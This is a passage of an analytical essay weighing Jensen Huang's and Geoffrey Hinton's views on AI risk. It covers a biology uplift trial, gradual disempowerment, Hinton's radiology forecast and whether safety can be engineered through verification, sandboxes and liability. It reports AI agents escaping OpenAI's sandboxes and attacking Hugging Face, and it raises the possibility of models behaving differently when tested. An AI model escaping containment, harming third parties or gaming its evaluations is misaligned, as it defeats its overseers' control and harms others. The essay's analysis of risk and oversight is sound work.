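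*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how useful that help is. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on five tasks. The tasks represent the general skills needed to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, and the virus used was harmless. The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI chatbots, and the other 77 people could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off.

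AI made no significant difference to the main result. Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The models often gave wrong answers on the task that needed the most precise technical detail. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, and the people using AI thought AI was less useful by the end than they had near the start.

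The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task by about 40 per cent, though they could not exclude a small negative effect. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

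The models are also out of date, since the trial ended in August 2025. Anthropic has since become more cautious about its own products. It uses two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for help with known kinds of weapon and a higher one for help with new kinds. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats that model as having reached the lower threshold.

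The higher threshold is the relevant one for extinction, because no known disease comes close to killing everyone. Even a model that crossed that threshold would supply only part of what RAND's scenario requires. A new weapon could kill millions and still leave billions alive. The possibility of millions of deaths is a good reason for strict safeguards, but it isn't much evidence for Hinton's figure.

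### What the Lancet commission found

In October 2026 a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet published a study of the greatest threats to human health this century. As news reports said, it ranked AI among the dangers that could end humanity, but it was referring to the malicious use of AI, including to make biological weapons. *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* (Dockrill, 2026) quotes the report as giving "extinction potential" to only two of its 17 threats, malicious AI and a nuclear war followed by famine. The commission considered both improbable. It left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions because they are so unlikely before 2100.

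The commission arranged the threats in a pyramid, according to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. AI and nuclear war are at the top because of the worst harm they could do, which doesn't mean the commission expects them to do the most. For the other threats, it estimated how many years of healthy life better policy could save by 2100. Obesity came first, with about 23 billion years.

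The commission's report gives two estimates of the odds of extinction from AI, 0.4 per cent from superforecasters and 3 per cent from AI specialists. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced both to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, so the report does not independently support them. The tournament also asked about extinction caused by AI in general, whereas the commission's category is malicious use.

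Even a low chance of extinction can justify the top ranking. If extinction took 40 years of healthy life from each of eight billion people, a 0.4 per cent chance of it would mean an expected loss of about 1.3 billion years, and a 3 per cent chance about 9.6 billion. Hinton's estimate of 10 per cent would mean 32 billion, more than the commission's figure for obesity. The comparison is rough, because no policy could remove the whole risk from AI.

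The commission and RAND disagree about nuclear war. RAND's researchers saw no plausible way for it to kill everyone, while the commission's co-chair Natalia Kanem spoke of a "non-zero risk". That is a much weaker claim than it sounds, because almost anything physically possible has a non-zero risk. Still, the experts on the pathways, whom Cantrill wants people to consult, don't always agree, even about weapons that have existed for 80 years.

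### Losing control without an attack

All of these scenarios involve a human or machine that sets out to do harm. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a way people could lose control without any such intent.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by explaining why economies and governments serve people reasonably well today. People can vote, strike and choose what to buy, but they think these institutions' dependence on people matters more, though it is less visible. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of the economy. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so neither can neglect people entirely for long.

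AI could remove this dependence. If it became cheaper and better than people at almost every job, companies that insisted on human managers would lose business to those that didn't. Wages would fall, and people would have less influence as customers. A state that got most of its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens want. Those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse. Each decision along the way may be sensible for whoever makes it.

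Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two possible outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on investments or government payments, but have little say in what the economy produces. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction.

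In this scenario, no AI needs to have the goal of killing people, and none has to hide. People would also have built the automated economy that lets AI run without them, so RAND's third requirement would already be met. RAND's conclusion that extinction requires an actor who intends it applies only to the three scenarios it studied, which don't include this one.

The early steps are easier to believe than the last. Governments already pay pensions to people who no longer work, and feeding everyone would cost a very rich economy only a tiny share of its output. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 attempt to map such dangers, describes a similar scenario in which displaced workers can't afford to survive, and much of its remedy is therefore to make sure that people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that a state which no longer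 needs its citizens might stop paying. It might, but citizens would have years to see this coming while they still had votes to use.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. This criticism seems fair, because mass unemployment could bring strikes, unrest or a change of government long before people became powerless, and any of these might slow AI down. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition to overcome it.

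Gradual disempowerment matters to the disagreement between Huang and Hinton even if it kills nobody. If people lived comfortably but had permanently lost the power to decide their future, RAND would not count the outcome because humanity would not be extinct, but Kulveit and colleagues would call it an existential catastrophe. Hinton has given the same 10 to 20 per cent chance for extinction and for a takeover. The obstacles RAND describes are a good reason to use a lower figure for extinction, especially over ten years, but they hardly affect the chance of a takeover.

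## Whether Hinton's predictions have been wrong

When Huang says that Hinton's predictions have all been wrong, he always cites Hinton's 2016 statement that AI would soon read medical scans better than radiologists, and that training new ones should stop. Radiologists are still in short supply, so the advice was bad. Hinton admits that his prediction about AI was much too early.

### What Hinton said in Toronto

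At a machine learning conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the coyote in the Road Runner cartoons, who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down yet. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would do better than radiologists within five years. He conceded that it might take ten, but said there were already plenty of radiologists.

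Gans, an economist who was there, remembers that nobody on stage objected. He separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from his advice to stop training doctors. Hinton was an expert on AI reading images, but whether to stop training doctors depends on how hospitals work, which he had not studied.

People who quote the remark tend to make it more extreme. On The Observation Deck, Bryan Cantrill links to an article of 24 September 2026 by the medical news site STAT and describes Hinton as predicting that radiology would cease to exist by 2021. In 凤凰网's account of the Klein interview, Huang says that Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists completely within five years. Both versions omit Hinton's allowance that it might take ten years, and both turn a claim about reading images into a claim about a whole profession. Hinton's advice encouraged the second error,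 because it makes sense only if reading images is most of a radiologist's job.

The forum post *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* took the allowance to mean that AI should be able to replace radiologists by November 2026, setting aside any legal requirement for a doctor. That month has passed and AI has not replaced them, so the allowance no longer helps him much.

### How he has revised the forecast

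Hinton first backed down in the New York Times in May 2025. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He also said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together. According to Stempniak's *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*, this would make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient".

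He was more candid on the Big Technology podcast on 8 June 2026. In *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a partial transcript of the interview, he gives two reasons for his mistake. He had assumed that faster reading would mean fewer radiologists, but hospitals do more scans instead. He had also misunderstood the job, basing his idea of a radiologist on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and spent his days interpreting scans without talking to anyone.

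Some accounts date this second revision to September 2026 because a clip of the interview spread on social media that month. Bolt (2026) correctly traces the clip to June in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, an opinion article published two weeks before the Klein episode.

Hinton also said in June that he had not thought of the remark as a public statement, because it was "just a lecture at a hospital". Gans's account and the video of the conference contradict this. Hinton may have been remembering another occasion, since he told the New Yorker in 2017 that he had said the same thing at a hospital and that it had been poorly received.

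Hinton still thinks AI will eventually read nearly all scans, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones, but says he was "way early". He doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer. His forecast now has no date, so nobody will be able to show that it was wrong in the way they could with the original.

### Radiologists ten years later

American diagnostic radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. Gans takes these figures from an essay by the writer Deena Mousa, who also found that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. In its 2024 census, the Royal College of Radiologists estimated that Britain had 29 per cent fewer radiologists than it needed.

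The number of radiologists is a poor test of the forecast, because the number of training places limits it. If AI had halved demand, radiologists who were already qualified might have stayed in work for lower pay. Vacancies and pay are better tests, and neither suggests falling demand. Mousa puts the average American radiologist's income at $520,000 in 2025, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. Prices rose by about 36 per cent over the same period, so the real increase was about 9 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) gives a higher average for 2025, $571,000.

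Bolt adds that the number of radiologists should grow by about 26 per cent "over the coming decades". This seems to be a projection to 2055 by the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, an American research group, and equals about 0.7 per cent a year. The projection depends mostly on how many doctors enter and leave the profession, so it can't show how AI will affect demand for radiologists.

If radiology programmes in the United States had followed Hinton's advice and stopped admitting people in 2017, the country would have about 5,000 fewer radiologists today. It had roughly 37,500 in 2023. Training takes about five years after medical school, so the classes that started from 2017 to 2021, with about 1,000 trainees each, would be missing.

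There is also a shortage of the technologists who operate the scanners. In the commentary *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, Jones (2026) and his co-author Patrick O'Donnell estimate that the San Francisco Bay Area has about 2,920 of them, some 600 fewer than is normal for a labour market of its size. Both men run programmes that prepare people for such jobs, so they have a reason to stress the shortage. But they also warn that AI may be taking over the routine work that beginners used to learn from. That could make a profession harder to enter even when it is short of experienced people.

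### How well AI reads scans

The best evidence that Hinton was partly right is the MASAI trial, a Swedish study of AI in breast cancer screening led by Kristina Lång of Lund University. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's X-rays, as is standard in much of Europe. In the other group, an AI system first gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

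| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings. Finding more cancers isn't always good, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers also counted cancers that appeared after a clear result and before the next screening. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer of these, according to results published in The Lancet in January 2026. That difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that using AI was not appreciably worse.

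A radiologist still looked at every examination, so the trial doesn't show that AI can replace radiologists. Breast screening also suits AI unusually well, because it involves millions of similar images and one main question. According to Mousa, most radiology models detect a single condition in one type of image, and a radiologist would need dozens of these models to cover a modest part of a day's work.

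AI models that can attempt any kind of scan were still well behind radiologists in 2025. That September, researchers published Radiology's Last Exam, a test of 50 difficult cases. Qualified radiologists diagnosed 83 per cent correctly, trainees 45 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 30 per cent. Two months later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51 per cent, more than the trainees. Scores from 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026, but they show that Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong even if it referred only to reading images.

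Radiologists have an average error rate of 3 to 5 per cent, or about 40 million errors a year worldwide, according to Smithsonian Magazine. An AI system could have a lower error rate and still need a radiologist to check it, because it makes some mistakes that a person would not, as Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University told Knowable Magazine.

It is less clear how many radiologists use AI. Huang said on Joe Rogan's podcast that "just about every radiologist" does, according to OncoDaily's *Jensen Huang Delivers a Powerful, Hopeful Answer to Gloomy AI Job Forecasts*. Seth, in *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, estimates that roughly half of radiologists in the United States do. He is a radiologist at a company that sells AI tools, so he has no obvious reason to guess low. AuntMinnie reports a survey in which about 64 per cent of radiologists said they used AI daily. Seth's estimate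 and the survey presumably cover different groups of people, because the share who use AI daily can't be larger than the share who use it at all.

### Why better image reading did not remove the job

Huang explains this by distinguishing a job's purpose from its tasks. "The job of a person has a purpose, and that purpose has many tasks," he said in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). He told Klein that a radiologist's purpose is to diagnose disease and care for patients, and that reading images is one of the tasks. He thinks AI can take over that task without removing the purpose, and that the same is true of software engineers, who would still have to invent products and solve problems if AI wrote 90% of the code.

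This fits Mousa's finding that interpreting images takes up only about a third of radiologists' time. Radiologists also supervise examinations, discuss results with other doctors, teach, and decide which scan a patient needs. Gans and two other economists identified several of these roles in *Prediction Machines*, their 2018 book about AI. They concluded that people would still have to choose the image, interpret the machine's output and sometimes overrule it, but they weren't sure those people would be radiologists.

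Some simple arithmetic shows how much a partial improvement can save. If a task takes up a share *p* of the working day and AI makes it *s* times as fast, then the time needed for the same amount of work is

$$(1 - p) + \frac{p}{s}$$

Suppose reading images takes 40 per cent of a radiologist's time and AI halves it. The same work then takes 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 of the original time, which frees one fifth of the day. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which Huang knows well from designing chips. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*, he explained that if computation is half of a problem, speeding it up a million times only doubles the overall speed.

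Whether hospitals then need fewer radiologists depends on how many more scans doctors order:

| Growth in demand for scans | Change in radiologists needed |
| --- | --- |
| None | −20% |
| 10% | −12% |
| 25% | None |
| 50% | +20% |

In this example, demand would have to grow by 25 per cent to keep everyone in work, or by 67 per cent if AI did all the reading instantly. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025, which would be just enough in the first case.

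Hinton and Huang both suggest that AI raised demand by making scans quicker to read. This may be partly true, but there were other reasons for demand to rise. Populations are ageing, and emergency doctors often order a scan because they lack time for a full examination or fear a lawsuit. Issue Number One (2026) quotes Eric Christensen of the Neiman institute, who says imaging can be "a diagnostic shortcut". If these pressures explain most of the growth, radiologists kept their jobs partly by luck, and workers in other fields can't count on a similar rise in demand.

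Rules and liability also slowed the adoption of AI. According to Mousa, a company that retrains an approved model may need new approval for it. Insurers are reluctant to cover AI diagnosis without a doctor because one faulty model could harm a great many patients.

AI does save radiologists time where it works well. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a tool at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, that saves a radiologist 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) describes new "AI-native" practices, which claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better.

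Huang's distinction is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that jobs will survive, because a job's purpose can remain even when far fewer people are needed to fulfil it. Farming still exists to feed people, but it employs a far smaller share of the workforce than it did a century ago. Hinton makes this point about call centres. He thinks demand for their services will not grow much as they get cheaper, so AI will replace all the workers. His interviewer replied that once AI handles the simple questions, staff can spend longer on the difficult ones and provide a better service. That could save some of the jobs if companies are willing to pay for it.

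Gans finds the survival of radiologists' jobs reassuring for other professions, because radiology was the obvious place for job losses to begin. But most of the tools radiologists have used so far are narrow, so their experience is weaker evidence of what will happen when one model can read any scan, write the report and discuss it with the patient's doctor.

### Hinton's other forecasts

Not all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. His most important one, that neural networks would work, was right. He began studying them in the 1970s, when most AI researchers had given up on them, partly because of a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of simple networks. In 1986 he helped to popularise backpropagation, the usual way of calculating the gradients from which a network learns. The results were disappointing for many years, but in the 2012 image-recognition contest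 his team's network had an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. A New Republic article by a young doctor whose job Hinton had expected to be obsolete by then says people credit his work with starting the current AI boom.

Some of his other forecasts have dates:

| When | Forecast | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1970s onwards | Neural networks will succeed | Right, after about 40 years |
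| May 2015 | Computers could have common sense and converse naturally within ten years | Largely right |
| November 2015 | No human-level AI before 2070 | Open, but he dropped it in 2023 |
| 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong at five years, right for some narrow tasks at ten |
| September 2017 | AI researchers should abandon backpropagation and start again | Wrong so far |
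| May 2026 | AI outdoes the best mathematicians within ten years | Open |

Hinton's 2015 forecast to the Guardian about conversation is more impressive than it may look now, because chatbots at the time could hardly keep track of a subject for more than a few sentences. But he said only that it *could* happen, and people still argue about whether AI has common sense. His 2017 remark to Axios is a clear failure, because developers still train all the leading models with backpropagation.

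Hinton is better at judging what AI will be able to do than when. Progress in neural networks and radiology was slower than he expected, but general progress in AI was much faster. In 2023 he therefore cut his estimate of how long AI would take to become as capable as people from several decades to between five and 20 years.

### Huang's own record

Huang has had a similar success. In 2006 Nvidia introduced CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for other calculations. He included it in every GeForce chip sold to gamers, who had no use for it. He told Fridman that this raised Nvidia's costs by half and wiped out its gross profit, and that the company's market value fell from perhaps $7 billion or $8 billion to about $1.5 billion. The decision took a decade to pay off. The Hoover Institution (2026) says that a March 2026 episode of Russ Roberts's podcast *EconTalk*, about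 Stephen Witt's book on Huang, covers why Huang bet on AI "when no one else did".

His forecasts about technology in general are more mixed:

| When | Forecast | Result so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2017 | AI will make fully automated cars possible within four years | Right only in a narrow sense |
| November 2023 | AI will be fairly competitive with people within five years | Open until 2028, but looks good |
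| February 2024 | Hardly anyone will need to learn programming | Partly right |
| January 2025 | Very useful quantum computers are probably about 20 years away | Open, but he backed away from it within months |

By October 2021, Waymo was carrying passengers without a driver in part of Phoenix, Arizona, but people could not buy a car that would drive itself anywhere. Whether the forecast about AI competing with people is accurate depends on what "competing" means. In early 2024, Huang said he meant passing tests that people take, which is a much lower standard than doing their jobs.

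Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do some calculations far faster than ordinary machines. When Huang said that very useful ones were 15 to 30 years away, the share prices of quantum computing companies fell sharply. In March 2025 he invited the heads of several of these companies on stage to explain why he was wrong, and in June he said quantum computing was reaching a turning point. He deserves credit for this, but so does Hinton for admitting his mistake about radiology.

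The forecast about programming is the most awkward for Huang. He told a conference in Dubai that speakers at such events had spent years urging children to learn computer science, and that the right advice was almost the opposite. He said AI would let everyone program in ordinary language. He meant this as good news, whereas Hinton was predicting the end of a career. But Huang's advice could also have discouraged students from going into software engineering, and in April 2026 he blamed AI warnings for that same harm.

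Zvi, a frequent critic of Huang who also owns Nvidia shares, says in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* that Huang has usually avoided "absurd predictions", though he found some "whoppers" in that interview. This seems fair. Huang also has an advantage over Hinton as a forecaster, because he can spend billions of dollars making his predictions happen, while Hinton can do little to make his hospital forecasts come true. Huang told Fridman that once he is convinced of a future, "there's no way it won't happen".

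We can't judge from these tables who is the better forecaster. They contain remarks that became famous, often for being wrong, and several of the forecasts have no clear test.

### From radiologists to extinction

The radiology forecast is some evidence that Hinton is overconfident about speed. He called a result "completely obvious", and five years later it had not happened. He also gave advice about a profession he knew mainly through one unsociable former student. It is reasonable to be more sceptical of his current claim that disaster may be ten years away or less.

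But a mistake about timing doesn't remove the danger. Suppose Hinton is right that the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, but the risk is spread over 20 years rather than ten. The yearly risk falls from about 1.05 to 0.53 per cent, and people have longer to prepare, but the total is still 10 per cent. Hinton has also underestimated the speed of AI progress in the past, so the period could be shorter than he thinks.

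Hinton is also much less confident about extinction than he was about radiology. An overconfident forecaster who says 100 per cent should lower his number, but it's not obvious whether a guess of 10 per cent should be raised or lowered. Even once the outcome was known, the Brier score for a single forecast like this would reveal little about its quality.

Hinton's failed forecast is more useful as a warning against predicting outcomes from AI's abilities alone. He predicted what would happen in hospitals from what AI could do, and overlooked patients, regulators, insurers and the rest of a radiologist's job. People who warn of extinction can make the same mistake if they conclude that everyone would die just because an AI was cleverer than people, and overlook the practical obstacles that RAND's researchers described.

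But some of the things that protected radiologists would not protect people from a hostile AI. Hospitals adopted AI slowly because people had to approve it, pay for it and accept the liability. The same caution could slow gradual disempowerment, but it would do much less against agents that act without permission, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

Radiology has no bearing on whether an AI agent would seek control as a means to its other goals. Hinton could be right about one and wrong about the other. Huang's wider complaint about AI doomers, that "their track record is horrible", has the same limitation, and he would also need to say which forecasts he means.

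## Whether AI safety is an engineering problem

Huang accepts that AI agents can do damage. He thinks companies can prevent it with methods that engineers already use for chips and cars, and that existing law can punish companies that don't try. If he is right, the odds of the catastrophe Hinton describes depend mostly on whether companies apply those methods.

### Huang's programme

Huang gave Klein his plan in pieces, mostly in answer to follow-up questions. In order, companies should:

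1. isolate AI systems under test, so that they cannot reach anything outside
2. tell the systems which means of reaching a goal are off limits
3. verify before release that they behave as intended
4. hold back whatever is not ready

If a lab cannot contain its experiments at all, it should close.

Klein asked what a lab should do if it didn't know how to align a system, and Huang said it shouldn't release the system. Klein pointed out that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack were still in testing. According to 冷眸, Huang then shifted his focus from the product to the lab, saying that the lab should find the cause and fix it. Klein's point is a good one, because a rule against releasing a system doesn't prevent it from causing harm during testing. Huang's plan offers only containment and the threat of closure against that kind of harm.

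TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut* (2026) quotes Huang's reason for closing such labs: "the cost to humanity, the damage is too great". But his condition is that a lab says it can't contain its experiments, which few labs would ever say. OpenAI believed its sandboxes were sealed in July, and it began repairing them after its agents escaped. On 26 September, Fortune reported that OpenAI's agents had escaped again and that the company was pausing training for a second time. Huang doesn't seem to have said how many escapes would prove that a lab can't contain its systems, or who would order it to close.

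Huang said that about 80 per cent of Nvidia's effort goes into verification, while most labs put about 80 per cent of theirs into capability. He expects the labs to reverse that balance, and Dina reports that he thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

Those figures imply a very large change, which Huang expects to happen without a new law. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses 20 for evaluation and 80 for capability work. Tenfold growth would bring evaluation to 200 units. If that were 80 per cent of the new total, the lab would have 250 units and would use only 50 for capability work. This calculation is rough, because effort includes people's time as well as computing.

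### How engineers verify a chip

A chip project starts with a written specification of what the chip must do for every permitted input. Designers then describe the circuit in code. Before a factory makes the chip, verification engineers simulate the circuit, feed it millions of inputs and compare the outputs with those of a separate model they wrote from the same specification. A mismatch means one of the two is wrong. The engineers also measure coverage, the share of the chip's functions and states that their tests have reached.

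Even a simple part has too many possible inputs to test them all. A circuit that multiplies two 64-bit numbers has

$$2^{64} \times 2^{64} = 2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

possible pairs of inputs. At a billion billion tests a second, checking every pair would take more than ten trillion years. For critical parts, engineers therefore use formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that the circuit matches its specification for every input.

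In 1994, Intel's Pentium chip got some divisions slightly wrong because a lookup table lacked a few entries. Intel estimated that the error would affect one random division in nine billion, but it still took a charge of $475 million, mostly to replace chips. A finished circuit is harder to patch than software, which is the main reason chip companies spend so much on verification.

Chip designers still make mistakes. In a 2024 industry survey, only 14 per cent of custom chip projects got the chip right at the first attempt. That year, Nvidia found a design flaw that reduced the number of usable Blackwell chips. Huang said the flaw was entirely Nvidia's fault, and the company corrected it before shipping the chips in large numbers. Verification works well for chips partly because a faulty chip can do no harm on a laboratory bench.

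### Where the comparison strains

Nobody can write a complete specification for an AI assistant, because that would require listing the right response to every request. Developers can write rules, such as a ban on using stolen passwords. But if an agent finds a password in a file that its user has shared, whether it may use the password depends on what the user wanted, and a test has to judge that too. Labs often use another AI model as the judge, and that model can also be wrong.

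Chip designers can also verify a chip one block at a time, since they know what each block is for. A neural network's weights come from training, and researchers understand only some of what the weights do, so they have to test the whole system and count failures.

Statistics limits how much this can prove. If a system fails with probability *p* on each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

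$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300,000 tests without a failure, a system's true failure rate could still be as high as one in 100,000. Ten times as many tests without a failure would lower that limit to one in a million. The system could still fail a thousand times in a billion tasks, and even one failure is too many if people cannot reverse it.

The formula also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use, which is doubtful for a model that can pick up signs that it is being tested. Engineers have seen this problem in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which had software that recognised an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but a network might learn similar behaviour without anyone intending it. Researchers caught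 Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road, which suggests that labs need to monitor AI in use as well as test it before release.

A lab that spent 80 per cent of its effort on verification, as Nvidia does, would know far more about its models than labs do now, but it still couldn't prove a model safe the way Nvidia can prove a multiplier correct.

### Verifying the sandbox instead

Huang could reasonably reply that engineers don't need to verify the model if they can verify what surrounds it. A sandbox is ordinary software and hardware, and a short specification can list the files the agent may read and the addresses it may contact, and forbid everything else. Engineers can prove that small systems of this kind are correct, as an Australian team did in 2009 for seL4, the core of an operating system, with about 8,700 lines of code.

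Nvidia has started selling a safety platform along these lines, which it launched on 28 September. In Fortune, Hong describes two parts of it. OpenShell puts agents in isolated environments and restricts their access to files, networks and credentials. Sentry runs on separate processors and watches the agents from outside. Nvidia says Sentry can stop an agent within milliseconds of an attempt to cross its boundary. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, said that the platform "could have stopped the breach" at Hugging Face if labs had used it early on. That's plausible, since OpenAI's own monitoring software would have raised an alarm in time if it had been in use, but Nvidia is making the claim about a product it sells.

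The approach has two weaknesses. First, most sandboxes are much larger than seL4 and depend on software that nobody has proved correct. Second, making computer security good enough for robust containment will probably take years, while AI is improving much faster, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The newsletter therefore predicts more escapes unless developers deliberately slow down. AI can also help defenders find flaws, so the gap may not keep growing, but an agent can still escape through any route that defenders miss.

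Containment's other weakness is that a useful agent needs access to the outside world. A sandbox can stop an agent from contacting a bank, but once a customer has authorised payments, the sandbox can't block only the ones the customer would have refused. Similarly, an AI that persuaded its operators to do something foolish would be using a channel they had opened for it. So containment is most useful during testing, when developers can restrict agents tightly, and less useful once customers give agents real work.

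Medicine is another precedent for Huang's view. Nobody has a complete specification of the human body, yet drug companies make reasonably safe medicines through trials and later monitoring. But regulators decide whether a new drug may go on sale, and Huang doesn't think AI needs a new law to give anyone that power.

### The employees' letter

Even if Huang's methods work, they help only if companies still use them when a rival may be about to overtake. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter Klein raised with him, is about this problem. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and more than 1,300 by the time of the interview. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan, as well as many ordinary researchers.

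They argue that companies may soon automate AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their one request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI development. They don't ask for a pause. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Fortune that they want the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

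Huang rejected the argument about pressure. "These are companies with agency," he said, and a company that thinks its product is unsafe is free not to launch it. He compared the labs to a carmaker, which has the power and the duty to hold back an unsafe car. But he accepted outside safety auditors, and pointed out that the financial industry already has independent audits.

Dina presents this as agreement with part of the letter, but the published statement doesn't mention auditors, which other people were asking for. *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports on a September letter from more than 100 experts calling for independent oversight of AI companies. The signatories include "Canada's so-called 'Godfather of AI'", a nickname journalists use for both Hinton and Bengio.

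A company can have agency and still be under pressure. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to release a model now or spend six more months testing it. These invented numbers show how good each result is for lab A and lab B:

| | B tests for longer | B releases now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A tests for longer** | A 8, B 8 | A 2, B 10 |
| **A releases now** | A 10, B 2 | A 4, B 4 |

A gains 2 by releasing now, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore release and get 4 each, although each would have got 8 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is why the signatories want coordination.

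OpenAI's behaviour gives both sides some support. Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that the company had paused training and evaluating its top models in September "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). So a lab can stop by itself, as Huang says, but it loses ground to competitors when it does, and one short pause doesn't show that a lab would accept a long one.

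### What product liability can do

"We have lots of laws and regulations. Apply it," Huang told Klein, as quoted by TechSpot. Though he didn't put it this way, enforcing existing law could resolve the dilemma. If releasing an untested model costs a lab 3 in expected damages, its payoffs in the table become 7 or 1 for releasing and stay at 8 or 2 for waiting. Waiting is then better whatever the other lab does, and the labs don't need to talk to each other.

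Under product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for injuries that its defective product causes, often even if it was not careless. This suits cars because accidents are frequent enough for companies to learn from, victims can usually show what hurt them, and the manufacturer can afford to pay. The law suits the Hugging Face attack less well because OpenAI's agents were not a product and Hugging Face had not bought them. Hugging Face could still sue for negligence, but it would have to prove that OpenAI had been careless.

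The larger difficulty is that no company can pay more than it has. If a release has a probability *p* of causing harm *H*, and the company is worth *W*, then

$$\text{expected penalty} \le p \times \min(H, W)$$

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, a little less than the world produces in a year. The expected damage is $1 trillion, but the expected penalty is at most $10 billion, because the developer can't lose more than it is worth. A developer that hoped to make $20 billion from an early release would go ahead, even though the expected damage is 50 times its gain. If the harm were extinction or a permanent loss of control, nobody could bring a case.

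Executives also care about prison and their own lives, so the formula understates their reasons to be careful. But liability deters executives only if they believe the danger is real, because a chief executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at zero will expect no penalty.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed a partial solution in which courts would award extra damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, and developers would have to carry insurance. An attack like the one in July might then cost a lab a great deal even if it did little harm. This would strengthen Huang's approach, but it would probably require new legislation. Governments regulate nuclear reactors directly rather than relying on lawsuits to keep them safe. In the United States, an operator needs a licence before it can start a reactor, and a 1957 law limits how much it must pay after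 an accident.

### The dispute over antitrust relief

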